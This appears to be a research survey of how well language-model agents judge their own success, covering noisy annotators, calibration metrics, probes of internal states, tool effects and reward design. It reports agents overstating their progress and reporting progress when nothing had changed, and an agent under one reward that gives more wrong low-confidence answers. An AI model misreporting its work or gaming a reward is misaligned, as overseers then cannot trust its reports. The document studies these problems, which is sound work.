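|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.62 | 0.175 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 5/32 ≈ 0.156 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 35% | 0.90 | 0 |

The agent could be badly overconfident at its highest confidence levels or perfectly calibrated, depending on how reliable the annotator is. More answers from the same annotator wouldn't show which, because the expected labels are the same in all four rows.

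### What more annotators add

A majority vote reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If three annotators are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a calibrated agent that reports 0.9 confidence appears to be right 88% of the time.

Disagreements between annotators provide more information than the vote because they show how unreliable the annotators are. With only two annotators, however, the agreement rate isn't enough to determine how often each is wrong. Suppose half the answers are right and the annotators agree on 62% of them. Each annotator could be wrong 25.5% of the time, or one could be wrong 2% of the time and the other 37.5%.

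Hanada and Futami prove that two annotators are enough to work out both annotators' error rates if the evaluator splits the answers into a low-confidence and a high-confidence group with different true success rates. In each group, the evaluator observes how often the first annotator says "right", how often the second does, and how often both do. These three rates from each group give six equations for six unknowns, which are the two error rates of each annotator and the success rate in each group. With three or more annotators the groups are unnecessary, for the same reason that three forecasters' error rates can be worked out from their reports.

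As with the forecasters, the annotators must make their errors independently, and the evaluator needs outside knowledge to rule out the mirror-image solution. It is enough to know that one annotator says "right" more often for right answers than for wrong ones. The results also require that an annotator's error rates depend only on whether the answer is right, not on the agent's confidence. This condition fails if the answers the agent finds hard are also hard for people.

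Hanada and Futami tested the correction by adjusting the probabilities of several classifiers on four data sets, with simulated annotators who met the assumptions. Adjusting the probabilities bin by bin to match the raw annotations increased the ECE on three of the four sets, in one case from 0.064 to 0.114. With corrected annotations, the ECE fell to between 0.008 and 0.024 on all four. Another test used images classified by real people. Earlier research suggested that their errors depended on the image, so the assumptions may not have held. Matching the raw annotations again made calibration worse when measured against the reference labels, and the correction improved it.

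### Wrong labels or real disagreement?

The correction also assumes that every case has one hidden right answer. If three doctors disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, at least one of them is wrong, and a biopsy could show who. But three readers could disagree about whether a comment is offensive without any of them making a mistake.

The annotations alone can't show which situation applies. Suppose half of all comments offend 70% of readers and the other half offend 30%. An agent that gives those figures as the probability that a randomly chosen reader will object is perfectly calibrated. But three readers per comment would produce exactly the same data as three annotators who are each wrong 30% of the time about a hidden fact. The correction would therefore treat every comment in the first half as truly offensive, and the agent's 70% as 30 percentage points too low.

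Asking the same readers again would average out random changes of mind, but a reader who gives the same minority answer every time may hold a different view or a misconception. The evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the agent is predicting a fact or people's opinions. In a small example of this problem, Meyer and colleagues left out a trivia question about the origin of French fries because they considered the answer disputed.

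## How well do language-model agents judge their own success?

An agent that repairs software or shops on a website may take dozens of steps and finish without learning whether it succeeded. In experiments, researchers record the outcome using hidden tests or a simulated environment. Many methods that calibrate an agent's confidence train on these recorded outcomes, so they only partly help an agent whose tasks nobody can score.

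### Confidence in the next step or in the whole run

At any point in a run, an agent could estimate how likely its current step is to be correct or how likely the whole run is to succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* uses the whole run as the target. The confidence at step t should satisfy

$$c_t \approx \Pr(\text{the run succeeds} \mid h_t),$$

where h_t is everything that has happened so far. A supervisor needs this number to decide whether to let the agent continue.

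Lin and colleagues point out that an agent can be calibrated about every step and still miscalibrated about the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, is 90% confident in each, and gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the run. If the errors are independent, 35% of runs succeed. If each run has either no wrong steps or ten, 90% succeed. If no two errors occur in the same run, every run contains exactly one and none succeeds. The agent's step confidences are the same in all three cases. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs do depend on each other, so multiplying the step confidences is not a reliable way to estimate the chance of success. Real agents can also notice and undo a wrong step, so one error doesn't always ruin the run.

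Step-level confidence is still useful for finding out where a run went wrong. In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked agents playing the video game Minecraft how confident they were in what they saw and, separately, in what they planned to do. On 30 tasks, the researchers checked perception against the game's record of the scene, and plans against whether the task succeeded. They used only prompts to get the agents' confidence, with no training on outcomes. Asking the agents to reason step by step improved their calibration, but they still struggled when several explanations fitted what they saw.

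### Stated confidence before, during and after a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Only Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend toward less overconfidence and toward telling these tasks apart more accurately.

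Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models 500 software-repair tasks with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked for a new estimate after every call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only OpenAI's GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after submitting their answer than after the first call. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

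Kaddour and colleagues also found that models that had seen a proposed repair were less well calibrated than models that judged the task beforehand. A preference for their own work did not explain the overconfidence. Asking the models to look for bugs in the repair, which requires no labels, improved their calibration.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports slightly more encouraging results. It tested eight multimodal models, which process images as well as text, on household tasks in a simulator where actions sometimes silently failed or finished work came undone. The agents' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as they worked. But they increasingly overestimated how much they had completed, often reported progress when nothing had changed, and missed setbacks. These mistakes made them overconfident, though their confidence still helped somewhat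 to tell correct judgements from incorrect ones.

None of these experiments trained the agents on outcomes, so they show how well agents can judge their own success when simply asked. The newest models in the study by Barkan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025. The later household results suggest that overconfidence has persisted since then.

### Long runs are usually failing runs

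Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, also relied on prompts alone, because token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models and labelled runs may not exist. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of tasks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66 depending on the tasks and the prompt.

One of Matsnev's results looks much better, but it mostly reflects how long the runs were. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, multiplying the confidences from all the steps in a run gave a score that separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. The number of steps alone did as well or better, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99. An agent that completes a chore can stop, while a failing one tends to keep trying until it runs out of steps, and each extra step makes the product smaller. On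 REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites, run length hardly predicted success.

Lin and colleagues found the same problem with four models and runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, so the researchers recommend measuring calibration separately at several checkpoints.

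*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tries to isolate what the agent knows about its current attempt. An agent's confidence may be higher in successful runs because the tasks were easy, because those runs were closer to their end, or because the agent recognised that the attempt was going well. To rule out the effects of difficulty and length, the study compares attempts at the same task at the same step:

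$$\Pr\bigl(c_{\text{successful attempt},\,t} > c_{\text{failed attempt},\,t} \mid \text{same task}\bigr).$$

This measure is an AUROC that uses only matched pairs. The study also resamples whole tasks to calculate the uncertainty of its main results, because all the steps in a run share one outcome.

The agent in these experiments, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, made 2,880 attempts at ALFWorld tasks during training. A Brier-score reward compared its confidence at every step with the eventual outcome. The method depends entirely on labels, which the simulator supplies automatically. Across four versions of the reward, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

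Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agent completed about 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, which implies that failed attempts were about four times as long. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Reporting 5.7% confidence at every step would bring the ECE close to zero.

The first three steps provide better evidence that the agent learned something useful, since the length of an attempt can't reveal much that early. AUROC on these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Before training, the agent gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check. After training, its first-step confidence helped identify tasks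 it would fail.

However, the agent did not get detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same ALFWorld task. These comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, because both the trained and the untrained agent had to succeed on some attempts at each task and fail on others. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, this ability improved at the start of a run, but the gain disappeared over the run as a whole. A supervisor could therefore use the trained agent's confidence to choose which tasks to give it, but there is much less evidence that a supervisor could use it to decide when to abandon an attempt and start again.

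### Signals from the run and from inside the model

One can derive an agent's confidence from what the model computes while it works, instead of asking the agent for it. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features of each run, mostly from the probabilities of its tokens. The features describe how these probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, and how they look at the start and end of the run. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, turns the features into a probability of success.

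The regression learns from labelled runs, while stated confidence and raw token probabilities need no labels. The table compares all three on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a very difficult exam (HLE).

| Signal | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | HLE ECE | HLE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
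| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Features of the whole run | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On HLE, ECE fell sharply but AUROC rose only slightly, so the regression probably learned mainly how rarely the agent succeeds there. On GPQA, the features also clearly helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Much of the fall in ECE there came from having labels, since using them to rescale the last step's token probabilities already reduced ECE to 0.139.

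*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* compares these features with two methods that read the model's internal states. One measures how far the internal state moves between stages of the run. The other averages the states at the points where the agent chose an action, and trains a classifier on the result. The agents had up to ten turns to solve tasks in Bash (a command-line language), SQL (a database language) or Python. They ran on three open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. Averaging the published results over the nine combinations of model and language gives:

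| Signal, all fitted with labels | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.55 | 0.220 | 0.036 |
| Features of the whole run | 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.055 |
| Movement of internal states | 0.70 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Internal states at actions | 0.76 | 0.179 | 0.042 |

An internal method scored best on both Brier score and AUROC in every combination. Token probabilities barely separated successes from failures, and their low ECE probably means the fitted confidences stayed close to the average success rate.

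The classifier on internal states gives the strongest signal in the study, but it uses actions from the entire run, so these results don't show how well it would work as an early warning. Each classifier was also tested on the same kind of task it was trained on, so it may or may not work on a new kind.

Without labels, the practical choice is often between an agent's stated confidence and its token probabilities. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the untrained model's token entropy (how evenly it spread probability over possible tokens) predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments. After training on outcomes, stated confidence was the better predictor. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's token probabilities had a higher AUROC than stated confidence on SimpleQA and GPQA, but not on HLE. Token probabilities therefore seem slightly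 better for someone without labels, when they are available.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested another label-free method on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They used the average probability of the tokens for the robot's first action as its confidence that the whole task would succeed. They then reworded the instruction in several ways and averaged the resulting confidences, while the robot still acted on the original wording. In simulations, this consistently reduced calibration error across models and tasks. Averaging evens out the effect of the wording, but any error that the wordings share remains. In a second method, which does need labelled trials, they corrected the confidence for each dimension of movement separately, because a robot may be overconfident about turning its wrist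 but not about closing its gripper.

### Does the confidence carry over to new tasks?

Methods that need labels would still be useful if they could learn from tasks with known outcomes and then work on tasks whose outcomes are unknown. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training their regression on some sets of questions and applying it unchanged to others.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE after transfer | ECE when trained on the test set's own kind of question |
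|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam | StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| Seven sets together | GAIA, tasks for general assistants | 0.118 | 0.142 |

The transferred regression was sometimes better calibrated than one trained on the kind of question being tested, and sometimes far worse. Zhang and colleagues think transfer works best between tasks that require similar thinking or have answers in a similar form. But someone without labels for the new tasks can't check whether the transferred regression is well calibrated on them.

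On HLE, the regression ranked runs as well after transfer as with direct training (AUROC 0.645 and 0.644). It was wrong only about how often runs with a given score succeed, so a small number of labels could help a lot. With 50 labelled runs, one can estimate the average success rate with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points and lower the confidences to match. This would be less effective on GPQA, where the AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.629.

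Training on many kinds of task seems to make the method more reliable. The regression trained on seven sets had the lowest ECE on GAIA of all the methods tested, although one trained on GAIA itself ranked the runs better, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647. An automatic judge labelled the outcomes in these experiments and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample, so differences of a few hundredths in ECE could partly reflect labelling errors.

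### How tools change an agent's confidence

An agent's tools can also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave the small model Qwen2.5-3B a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for maths problems. They compared its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong both with and without the tool:

| Questions | Tool | Without tool | With tool | With tool, after training to use it |
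|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, competition maths | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues think this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns some text, which may share words with the question without answering it. The model seems to treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

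The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the model used search only for factual questions and Python only for maths. Confidence in wrong answers also doesn't measure overall calibration. On Natural Questions, search and training together raised accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%, and the trained agent's ECE was 0.53. If the confidence of 0.88 without search was typical of all the model's answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy had been about 0.72. So overall calibration on these questions probably improved, even though wrong answers became harder to spot. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives a gap of about 0.67 without search and 0.70 with it.

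Xuan and colleagues then trained agents to report their confidence more accurately, using questions with known answers. One obvious reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. This reward gives agents little reason to attempt hard questions, since an agent that has a 20% chance of being right and honestly reports 20% confidence earns only 0.04 on average. With this reward, the ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.09, but accuracy also fell, to 22.3%. The agent became well calibrated partly by giving wrong answers and assigning them low confidence.

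Their alternative separates right answers from wrong ones more strongly. With confidence q, the reward is

$$\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right,}\\[2pt] -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

When β₁ and β₂ are equal, the agent still does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If both are 1, the honest agent in the last example now earns an average of 0.24. In the experiments, accuracy on Natural Questions rose slightly to 45.5%, while the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30, which is still high. The improvement carried over to an unfamiliar set of questions, where the ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19, and to live web search. On the 2024 competition maths problems, the ECE of a similar agent with Python fell only from 0.69 to 0.57.

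### When to look something up, ask or hand over

An agent can use its confidence to decide whether to seek more information before it answers. In Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), *Calibrate-Then-Act*, a right answer is worth 1 if the agent gives it straight away and γ, a number below 1, if the agent searches first. The agent should therefore search when

$$\gamma \times \Pr(\text{right after searching}) \ \ge\ \Pr(\text{right without searching}).$$

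Qwen3-8B answered 22.6% of the test questions correctly on its own and 57.8% after searching. If γ is 0.5, it should search whenever its chance of being right without help is below about 29%. Its stated confidence was useless for this decision. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.618, which implies an average confidence of about 84% if the model was overconfident throughout. An agent that trusted such figures would almost never search.

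Ding and colleagues used labelled questions to replace each confidence the model stated with the success rate observed at that confidence, which cut the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.029. They then put the corrected figure in the model's prompt and let it decide whether to search. The average reward was 0.293, compared with 0.283 when the model decided without the figure, 0.226 when it never searched and 0.213 when it always searched. Better calibration thus improved only slightly on the model's own reasoning about whether to search.

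Providing the probabilities helped far more in a puzzle where one of three boxes contains a prize and checking a box reduces the reward. The same model followed the best strategy in 94% of cases with the probabilities and 23% without them. Models may therefore be fairly good at acting on probabilities but bad at producing them. Barkan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by offering models a series of programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

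In that experiment, the models learned the result of each job they accepted. They could solve half of the jobs, yet every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50% even after eight offers. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 still earned much more over time, mainly because seeing a few results led them to accept fewer jobs.

Without such feedback, models seem to delegate too little. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 490 maths problems and let them solve or delegate each one. Every model attempted more problems than it got right in a separate test, and some attempted nearly all of them.

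An agent that is unsure because the request is unclear should ask the user instead of searching or handing the task over. In Matsnev's method, the agent reports its confidence in its next action and separately rates how incomplete the request seems, from 0 to 1. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask. The method needs no labels. Matsnev tested it on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked an important detail. On the household tasks, the F1 score, which combines how often the agent asks when it should with how often its questions are warranted, was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, averaged over five models.

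The results varied a lot between models and tasks. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete household requests, and 94% of the household requests it asked about were incomplete. For shopping requests, these figures were 11% and 27%. The extra reporting may have distracted the agents slightly. Their average success rate across all the experiments was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% when they reported a single confidence and didn't keep a record of it.

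Lin and colleagues argue that one should ask whether an intervention would change the outcome, as well as whether a mistake can be undone. If a human can't help a run that has a 90% chance of failing, their time is better spent on a run with a 40% chance of failing that they could rescue. Estimating how much an intervention would help is harder than estimating the chance of failure, because it requires knowing what would have happened both with and without help.

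Without labelled data, an agent can't apply the correction that Ding and colleagues used, and it doesn't know how often it would be right after searching. It can still rank its answers by stated confidence or by agreement between repeated attempts, which is enough to decide where to use a fixed number of searches or human reviews. If a search takes almost no effort and usually helps, the agent should search unless it is very likely to be right already, so a rough confidence estimate is enough. If checking takes a lot of effort, the decision depends on the exact success rate, and the agent needs at least a few labelled cases to estimate it.
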